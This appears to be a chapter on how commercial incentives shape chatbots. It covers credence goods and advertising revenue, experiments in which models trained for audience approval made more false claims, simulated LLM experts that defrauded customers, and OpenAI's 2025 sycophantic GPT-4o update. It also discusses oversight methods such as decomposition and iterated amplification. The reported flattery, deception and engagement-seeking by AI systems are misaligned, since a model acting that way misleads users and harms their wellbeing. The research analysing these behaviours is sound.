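In the general model, an employer chooses a bonus rate, α, for a task it can measure. The worker also has a second task that the employer can't measure at all. If the worker does some of both, the best bonus rate is:

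α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort rises as they do more of each task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each extra unit put into the measured one. A noisy measure (a high σ²) makes pay unpredictable, and r is how much the worker minds that. The denominator allows for this risk and equals 1 if the worker does not mind it.

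For such a worker, with B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2, the best bonus rate is 0.5 if each extra unit of measured effort displaces a quarter of a unit of the other kind. If it displaces half a unit, the best rate is zero, and if it displaces more, the employer should penalise good results on the measured task. Work on one task can also make the other easier, as cleaning up data sometimes does. The ratio is then negative, and the employer should pay a larger bonus than if the tasks were unrelated.

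Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, using the example of home remodelling. A homeowner can easily see whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some of these unmeasured qualities, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The proof assumes that contractors will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and do not care how they divide it among tasks. Any bonus, however small, would then lead them to put all their effort into meeting the deadline. Real contractors probably take some pride in their work, so a small bonus would do less harm than the theorem implies.

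A model trained to raise the return rate has nothing like this pride. The closest thing to a smaller bonus is a larger penalty for differing from the starting model, which helps preserve whatever accuracy the starting model had.

In all these examples the employer wants the unmeasured work done, so a badly chosen bonus is the employer's mistake. A chatbot company may differ, because it may earn money from return visits whether or not users benefit. Suppose a unit of user benefit is worth as much to the company as v points on the return rate, perhaps because of later recommendations or avoided lawsuits. An hour on accuracy is then worth 0.4 + v points to the company, compared with 1 for an hour on tone, so accuracy is more profitable if v is greater than 0.6. A company that works on tone is making a mistake that better management could correct if v is 0.8, but is maximising its profits if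 v is 0.3.

### What customers can find out

Customers can reward a company for helping them only if they know that it did. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish goods by how buyers learn about them. Buyers already know what petrol is like, but they have to inspect clothes before buying them and drink a wine to learn what it is like. They can't judge the quality of a credence good, such as a car repair, even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry after paying the bill, because the expert may have charged for work that was unnecessary or never done.

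A single chatbot may sell several of these goods.

| Product | What the user soon learns | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | Whether the program runs and does its job | Security holes and failures on rare inputs |
| Medical advice | Whether it was clear and reassuring | Whether it was right, since many illnesses pass by themselves |
| Companionship | Whether the conversation was pleasant | Whether a year of such conversations improved the user's life |

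Companionship is hard to classify because users want different things from it. Someone who wants a pleasant evening knows whether they had one, but a user hoping to be less lonely may find it hard to tell, even after a year, whether the chatbot helped or took time away from friends. The return rate is a much better measure of whether users enjoyed their evenings than of whether they became less lonely.

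In the chatbot example, suppose that a unit of benefit is worth 2 points to the company when the user learns of it, and nothing otherwise. The company then does better by choosing accuracy only if more than 30 per cent of users learn whether the answers were right. A coding assistant could easily pass that threshold, but a medical one might not.

### How the company earns its money

The source of revenue also affects what is profitable to measure. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company 2 cents in computing. The company keeps $14 from a subscriber who sends 300 messages and $2 from one who sends 900. If a free user brings in 3 cents of advertising per message at the same computing cost, the company keeps $3 a month at 300 messages and $9 at 900. More use therefore reduces the company's profit from subscribers and increases its profit from free users.

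In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping advertisements out of Claude. Advertising would encourage the company to maximise how long and how often people use Claude, even though the most useful conversation might be short. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant funded by advertising also has a reason to look for something to sell. This incentive is real, though the argument also promotes Anthropic's business model, since the company earns its revenue from subscriptions and business contracts.

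OpenAI, by contrast, announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements for users of its free and cheapest plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that the company does not optimise for time spent. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, pointed out that these principles are written in the present tense and that OpenAI has not committed to keeping them.

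Keeping them may become more expensive as the business grows. Advertising revenue reached an annualised rate of $1 billion within 200 days of launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By early December, after a spike in sales on Cyber Monday, the rate was $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Spread across more than a billion weekly users, that is less than $3 per user per year, while the cheapest paid plan costs $96 a year.

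In the economic model of *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), advertising can also make it profitable to serve people who would get no useful service from a company that sold only subscriptions. But when plans with and without advertisements are offered side by side, the middle plans are worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. A legal cap on advertising therefore reduces commercial interference, but it also reduces revenue that can pay for better service.

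*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) uses another model to compare the advertising policy that earns the most with the one that maximises welfare. The two policies agree except where an advertisement makes little difference to revenue. This is only partly reassuring, because welfare in the model includes the company's subscription income as well as the user's benefit.

Subscriptions have their own problems. The company wants people to renew, but a monthly subscriber does so at most 12 times a year. Return visits come sooner and more often, so the company may use them to predict renewals and then start training its AI to increase visits. The company also profits from subscribers who rarely use the product and forget to cancel.

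Whether paying for results solves the problem depends on how the contract defines a result. Suppose a shop pays an AI company $1 for each complaint its chatbot resolves, and counts a complaint as resolved if the customer does not write again within a week. The AI company earns as much from a customer who gives up as from one who gets a refund. The closest parallel is piecework, in which workers earn a fixed amount per item. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piecework is fairly rare in manufacturing, and that factories that use it often check quality carefully. Payment per result should similarly work best where the buyer can easily check the result, as with code that comes with thorough tests.

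### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, and used 1,024 source texts per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

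A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or event. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source material. The table shows the results for text feedback.

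| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% |

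False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article gave the number as at least 78. Populist rhetoric also increased in both models' campaign statements.

The paper's summary makes the sales result sound larger than it was. It reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The share of deceptive pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, a relative increase of 14.0 per cent. The two figures in the summary also come from different training methods, and the method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent.

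The extra deception was also too rare to explain the extra sales. With text feedback, Llama made about 3 more misleading pitches per 1,000 but won about 59 more contests per 1,000 than it would have by chance. Most of the improvement must have come from something GPT-4o did not count as deceptive, such as clearer writing or more flattering descriptions. For sales, at least, deception looks more like a by-product of the training than the reason it worked. Qwen's social media posts are more worrying, because false claims nearly tripled.

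Simulated audiences may not behave like real ones. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches by asking people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This suggests that the simulation captured people's first impressions. But participants never received the products, so they had no chance to find out what a watch case was really made of and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

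The results also depended on who was in the simulated audience. When the researchers replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, the trained models still won more contests, and misleading sales claims and populism still increased on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by about 6 per cent. The experiment also had no rival companies, since each model's messages competed only with each other during training. The results therefore show the effect of training for approval, which a monopolist could also do.

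### What makes accuracy pay

Economists have studied what keeps sellers honest when customers can't judge their work. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) describes a market in which four experts compete for four customers, each equally likely to have a small or a big problem. A solution is worth 10 to the customer. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while a thorough one costs 6 and solves both kinds. Only the expert knows which treatment the customer needs.

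Without any rules, a selfish expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges for the thorough one. Customers expect this, so the highest whole-number price they will pay is 3. At that price they gain 7 half the time and lose 3 the other half, an average gain of 2, which is slightly better than the 1.6 they get by staying away. Experts make 1 per customer, and customers and experts together earn 12. If the law makes experts solve every problem, the price rises to 5, each customer gains 5, and the combined earnings rise to 24.

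The theory predicts that customers would do equally well if they could verify which treatment they had received, because they would then choose experts who made the same profit on both treatments and had no reason to cheat. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) tested these predictions in an experiment with 936 people. Liability had a crucial effect, verification had a minor one, and letting experts build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but did not make the market more efficient unless experts were liable.

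Liability would help with AI in the same way, but a customer must notice the harm and prove who caused it. Erlei and Meub point out that an expert's fraud or negligence is often impossible to prove. Someone who took bad medical advice from a chatbot and recovered slowly may never suspect the advice.

Reputation may work better for real companies than it did in the experiment. In theory, experts who know which round is the last will cheat in it. Customers expect this, so experts have no reason to be honest in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A company with no planned end date does not face this problem. Customers can also warn each other. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved the service people got, though letting customers diagnose their own problem did not. Ratings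 are less useful when customers can't tell whether the advice was right.

A company that depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid strong short-term incentives. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote their paper, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically had no bonus based on sales or profit. In their model, this is because franchisees own the restaurant's future value and so have a reason to protect it. Salaried managers don't own it, and a sales bonus would tempt them to neglect it. The same reasoning suggests that a chatbot company should not base its product teams' pay on weekly return visits if its most valuable asset is users' trust.

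The company may still get this wrong because trust responds slowly. Suppose v is 0.8, so that an hour on accuracy is eventually worth 1.2 points, but users take six months to notice the improvement. A two-week trial would show a gain of only 0.4 points, so the managers would choose tone even though accuracy would earn the company more.

Expert buyers can check quality themselves. Commercial construction contracts commonly include incentives for finishing on time, while home remodelling contracts rarely do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality, which stops builders from doing poor work to meet the deadline. Similarly, a software firm can test a coding assistant for a month before paying for a thousand licences. But the buyer is not always the user. A shop that buys a customer service chatbot may test carefully whether it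 reduces refunds, even though the customers who use it don't want fewer refunds.

Staff may also care about users whether or not it pays. Erlei notes that human experts in these markets are often more honest than self-interest predicts, but this honesty does not automatically carry over to AI. Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1 play both experts and customers. By default, the AI experts tried to defraud customers and kept doing so over 16 rounds. The AI customers did not discipline the experts, because they looked for low prices and ignored what the experts stood to gain by cheating. When the researchers instructed the experts to care about fairness or total welfare, dishonesty almost disappeared.

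A company's staff could therefore build their values into its products. Whether this helps the company depends on what customers can see. In one of Erlei's experiments, human experts could hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its objective. Many chose to maximise everyone's total gain. When customers could see the objective, these experts won business from selfish ones, but the improvement disappeared when it was hidden. Published principles like OpenAI's are a step towards disclosure, but users can't see whether training follows them.

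### Where the commercial claim holds

The claim that companies will choose measurable targets over user benefit is most plausible for a free companionship app funded by advertising. Each extra conversation earns money, and users can't easily tell whether the app is improving their lives. If it isn't, they would find it hard to prove harm in court. The claim is much weaker for a coding assistant that software firms test before they buy and reconsider every year, because a tool that wastes programmers' time will probably lose customers. For medical advice, it depends on the customer. A company would have a strong reason to make its advice accurate for hospitals, which keep records of outcomes and can sue, but might have little reason to do so for anonymous users of a free website.

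Christiano predicted manipulation, which is worse than neglect. In the chatbot example, work on tone neither helps nor harms users. A third option is for the team to spend its time making users feel guilty about leaving. An hour of this adds 1.5 points to the return rate and takes away 1 unit of benefit, so it earns the company 1.5 − v. When v is low, the company gains little by helping users and loses little by harming them. It does best by working on accuracy if v is above 0.6, on tone if v is between 0.5 and 0.6, and on guilt if v is below 0.5.

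Christiano's prediction that profit will eventually come mostly from manipulation therefore requires v to be low across much of the economy. As AI systems take over work that customers can't judge, v could fall, but better ways of checking that work, or stronger liability, could raise it again.

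## What happened when chatbots were tuned to please and retain users

Long before chatbots had a mass audience, social media companies had to choose between what they could measure and what users valued. A company like Twitter can't ask its users about every post, but it can predict whether they will reply to it, share it or linger on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten such behaviours. Their experiment tested whether this method picked the tweets that users said they wanted.

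### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, and rated its emotions and politics. The table shows how the algorithm's picks differed from the latest tweets.

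| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger in the tweet (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

A difference of 0.06 standard deviations is tiny. If ratings were normally distributed, which is only roughly true, users would prefer the algorithm's pick to one of the latest tweets about 52 per cent of the time. For political tweets, they would prefer the algorithm's pick about 45 per cent of the time, and that pick would be the angrier of the two about 70 per cent of the time.

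Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The company was therefore holding people's attention partly by showing them political tweets they would rather not see, although across all tweets it was giving them very slightly more of what they wanted.

Twitter could instead have ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing each person's ten highest-rated tweets from the twenty or so collected. These were less angry and partisan than the algorithm's picks. But hostility fell almost entirely because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preferences may be a better target than clicks, but people can also want things that are bad for them or for others.

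The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so a real feed might do better. The study also measured only immediate reactions. Other researchers found that the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between political sides over periods of up to three months.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

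A chatbot company can count how often people come back and ask them to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had done well with test users. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down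 ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This can happen even if none of the signals gets worse. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 70 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.69. If the primary signal's weight falls to 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The two answers tie at 60 per cent, so a developer who gradually gave user ratings more weight might see little harm before that point.

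OpenAI then reviewed the new version, and the results of its automated tests were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing the results with those of the old one. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Its managers weighed the good test results against the unease of a few people and chose to launch. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call".

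The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

### What employees told The New York Times

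In November 2025 The New York Times published an account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously (reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He said this was "controversial at the time". By April 2025, the newspaper reported, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

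The account also describes how OpenAI chose the April update. Engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on users. A version that staff called HH did best. This process is close to the trial and error that Christiano described.

Some parts of the story come from OpenAI itself, while others depend on people the newspaper did not name.

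| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Rewarding the model for good user ratings probably added to the flattery | Company statement |
| Test users liked the new version | Company statement and four unnamed employees |
| Test users were more likely to return each day | Four unnamed employees |
| Testers felt that something was off | Company statement and an unnamed member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone |
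| That team discussed the problem as sycophancy before the release | Three unnamed employees |

OpenAI's statement differs from the employees' account on the last point. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the hands-on testing. Managers had some warning either way, but the warning the employees describe was much more specific.

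Once HH was public, its flattery was easy to spot. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI replaced HH with a less extreme version from late March, which staff called GG. OpenAI called GG more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

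The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes such a crisis or whether these people would have had one anyway. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures don't establish whether ChatGPT was the cause either.

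The percentages help explain why an A/B test might miss serious harm. A test on 10,000 users would include about 7 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 15 with signs of heightened attachment. Even if the new version harmed all of them, the average results would hardly change. If they responded by talking to the chatbot every day, the return rate would rise slightly, which would count as a success. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress.

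### Return visits as a sign of usefulness

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked", it added. But it also tracked whether people returned each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave The New York Times the same explanation that November.

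This argument is reasonable for work users can check themselves, such as spreadsheet formulas, but weaker for advice they can't judge. A helpful answer may also lower the return rate. If ChatGPT explains a user's blood test results clearly on Monday, the user may have no reason to open it on Tuesday.

OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable that month, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusional ideas more. In October, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

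Some users thought GPT-5 was cold and said they had lost a friend. Within days of its launch, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees with access to it. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

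In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and newer models now offered some of the warmth that people had liked in it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that thousands of protest messages appeared in the live chat of a podcast with Altman as a guest. Other users tried to recreate GPT-4o on their own computers, using the developer version that OpenAI still offered. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that GPT-4o had about 100,000 daily users, assuming 100 million people used ChatGPT each day. The number may be several times larger, since The New York Times had referred to hundreds of millions of daily ChatGPT users.

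The protests show how strongly some people valued GPT-4o, but not whether it was good for them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills. She also thought some users might grieve for it as they would for a friend. Someone who has found real support and someone who has become dependent may both visit every day and protest when the company removes the model.

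### Whether people prefer advice that harms them

An experiment can measure separately how much people like a chatbot and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also approved of 47 per cent of actions that involved harm, deception or lawbreaking, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

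On ordinary requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's action 39 per cent of the time. The paper gives the models' rate as "48% higher". Its chart suggests this means percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87 per cent. These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 requests, so the 87 per cent leaves out most of its replies.

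Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of agreeable replies compared with critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

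| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants preferred the agreeable replies, which made them less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted the agreeable models more. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had received agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had received critical ones.

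The reply affected people's judgement of the dispute in about the same way whether it sounded warm or machine-like. OpenAI may therefore be able to make ChatGPT friendlier without making it endorse whatever users do.

The experiments have important limits. They had no neutral condition, so the effects combine the influence of approval with the influence of criticism. In the real disputes, nobody knew who was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants may have owed nobody an apology, in which case becoming less willing to apologise did no harm. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because other people had already judged them, though only by the standards of one online community. The researchers also asked people whether they would return, but did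 not observe whether they did. The employees' account of HH suggests that people's actual behaviour can change in the same direction.

A smaller experiment by Braeden Hall and William Hart, published in October 2026, also tested an ordinary chatbot. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. Those with the agreeable chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed answers. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

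### A month of daily conversations

These experiments involved a single conversation, but a company that tries to increase return visits will affect people over months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

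People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely they had been at the start. They also spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so loneliness might have led people to use it more, in which case reducing their use would not necessarily help. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole study, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season or holidays could have caused this.

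Random assignment shows that a chatbot's design changes how much people use it. Participants with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, 42 per cent more than the 4.35 minutes for those with text. For a given amount of use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text users, although these advantages faded as daily use increased. This is some evidence that a more engaging chatbot need not be worse for people, but it is hard to interpret because the voice itself increased use. Adjusting for use may hide any harm the voice caused by increasing it.

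### Advertising, agents and lawsuits in 2026

Chatbots still agree with people too readily in 2026, at least in some tests. *When the market asks no price* reports results from ELEPHANT, a benchmark presented at a machine learning conference that year. When researchers gave models both sides of the same moral conflict, the models affirmed both in 48 per cent of cases. Researchers can use this test without deciding who was right, because a chatbot that tells each opponent they are right must be misleading at least one of them.

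The problem appears to be partly fixable. Lee describes simulations at Georgia Tech in which telling chatbots not to simply agree reduced replies that supported delusions by 73.8 per cent. But the incentive to agree may remain. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues that linked chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions to longer conversations. This correlation may arise because people with strong delusions both talk for longer and draw more agreement from a chatbot.

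Longer conversations became more valuable to OpenAI when it began showing advertisements in February 2026. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In January, a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) had suggested that OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent would be the hardest of its advertising promises to keep.

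OpenAI chooses advertisements with a separate system from the one that writes ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how a language model reads the conversation and suggests suitable advertisements. This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to influence an answer directly, but OpenAI still has a reason to want more conversations.

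That reason is still fairly weak. OpenAI has projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, more than ten times what advertising would bring in over a full year even at the pace that followed Cyber Monday. The company also reported in March that it had found no effect on "consumer trust metrics" in its tests and that few people dismissed the advertisements (OpenAI (2026)). These results are mildly reassuring about the advertisements but provide little evidence about the quality of the answers, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted a chatbot more when it agreed with them.

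AI agents make time spent a less useful measure. OpenAI gave the example of an agent booking a doctor's appointment or summarising an inbox while the user does something else. The company could count completed tasks instead, which is closer to what users want. But it would need to check whether the agent booked the right appointment and whether the summary left out an important message.

Lawsuits could make serious harm more expensive for AI companies. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death cases. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his own life in April. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Such cases give a company a strong reason to prevent the worst outcomes, but are much less likely to discourage milder flattery, because few people would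 sue over it.

### Mistake, policy or ordinary product testing

OpenAI presents the April release as an honest mistake about what its measurements meant. A thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer, so it was reasonable to expect the ratings to help. The company also began withdrawing HH three days after finishing the rollout, which suggests it didn't want a flattering model.

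There is also evidence that OpenAI should have known better. Some of its employees had worried about emotional dependence since 2020, when Replika, an app that offered AI companions, was using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. But no published evidence shows that OpenAI's managers knew that HH in particular flattered people and released it for that reason.

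Alternatively, this may have been ordinary product testing, in which a company releases something, finds a fault and fixes it. GPT-5 supports this view, because OpenAI made its default model less validating even though some customers objected. If the Code Orange message is accurate, the safer model also made it harder to attract users, so OpenAI gave up some engagement to reduce harm. However, the correction was slow. OpenAI withdrew the most obvious flattery within days but kept GPT-4o as the default for more than three months after that.

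The April release is best explained as a mistake, though OpenAI made that mistake more likely by trusting its numbers over its testers. The October target is harder to explain this way, because by then the company knew that daily use could rise for bad reasons. Still, a company can gain 5 per cent more daily users by making a better product, and it is unclear from the published account how OpenAI meant to do it. The target shows that OpenAI still wanted more frequent use despite knowing this risk, but it does not show that the company had decided to manipulate people.

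Christiano's argument does not require such a decision, since trial and error is enough. He also expected repairs to fail eventually, but in this case users complained about absurd praise and OpenAI quickly fixed the worst of it. Subtler agreement might not draw complaints, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the agreeable models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

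## Helping people judge: decomposition, critique and debate

People can easily miss subtle flattery or a convincing error, and much of the research on scalable oversight is about getting AI systems to help them notice. A system can answer small questions that together settle a large one, point out flaws in another system's work, or argue against that system in front of a human judge. Each method, if it worked, would let someone reach a verdict in ten minutes that would otherwise take days.

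### Splitting a judgement into smaller ones

Decomposition means splitting a judgement into smaller ones that an overseer can make reliably. The labeller who had ten minutes to compare summaries of a supply contract never reached the price clause on page seventy. Nine labellers could instead read ten pages each and list every clause that affects the price, and a tenth could compare the summaries with their lists. One of them would find the clause, but together the ten would need at least as much time as one careful reader. Decomposition saves human time only if AI systems do most of the small tasks and people can rely on the results.

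In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a question by splitting it into parts and giving each part to a copy of an AI assistant. Developers train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and the person then uses copies of the new assistant on harder questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as automating and amplifying a "baseline human judgement".

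If a person can combine ten answers at a time, three rounds produce an assistant that does the work of 1,000 copies of the original. Mistakes can also build up with each round. Suppose 2 per cent of the original assistant's answers are wrong, and a combined answer is right only if all ten parts are. If the mistakes are independent and nobody catches them, 18 per cent of answers will be wrong after one round and 87 per cent after two. Iterated amplification therefore needs people to notice errors as they combine the parts, or questions that can still be answered correctly when a few parts are wrong.

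Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues also proposed in 2018, uses AI assistants to help people evaluate work. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. For the contract, one assistant might find every clause about prices and another turn the indexation formula into worked examples. People use these assistants to rate summaries, and developers use the ratings to train the reward model for a summariser. The summariser can then help people evaluate something harder, such as advice on which of five suppliers to choose.

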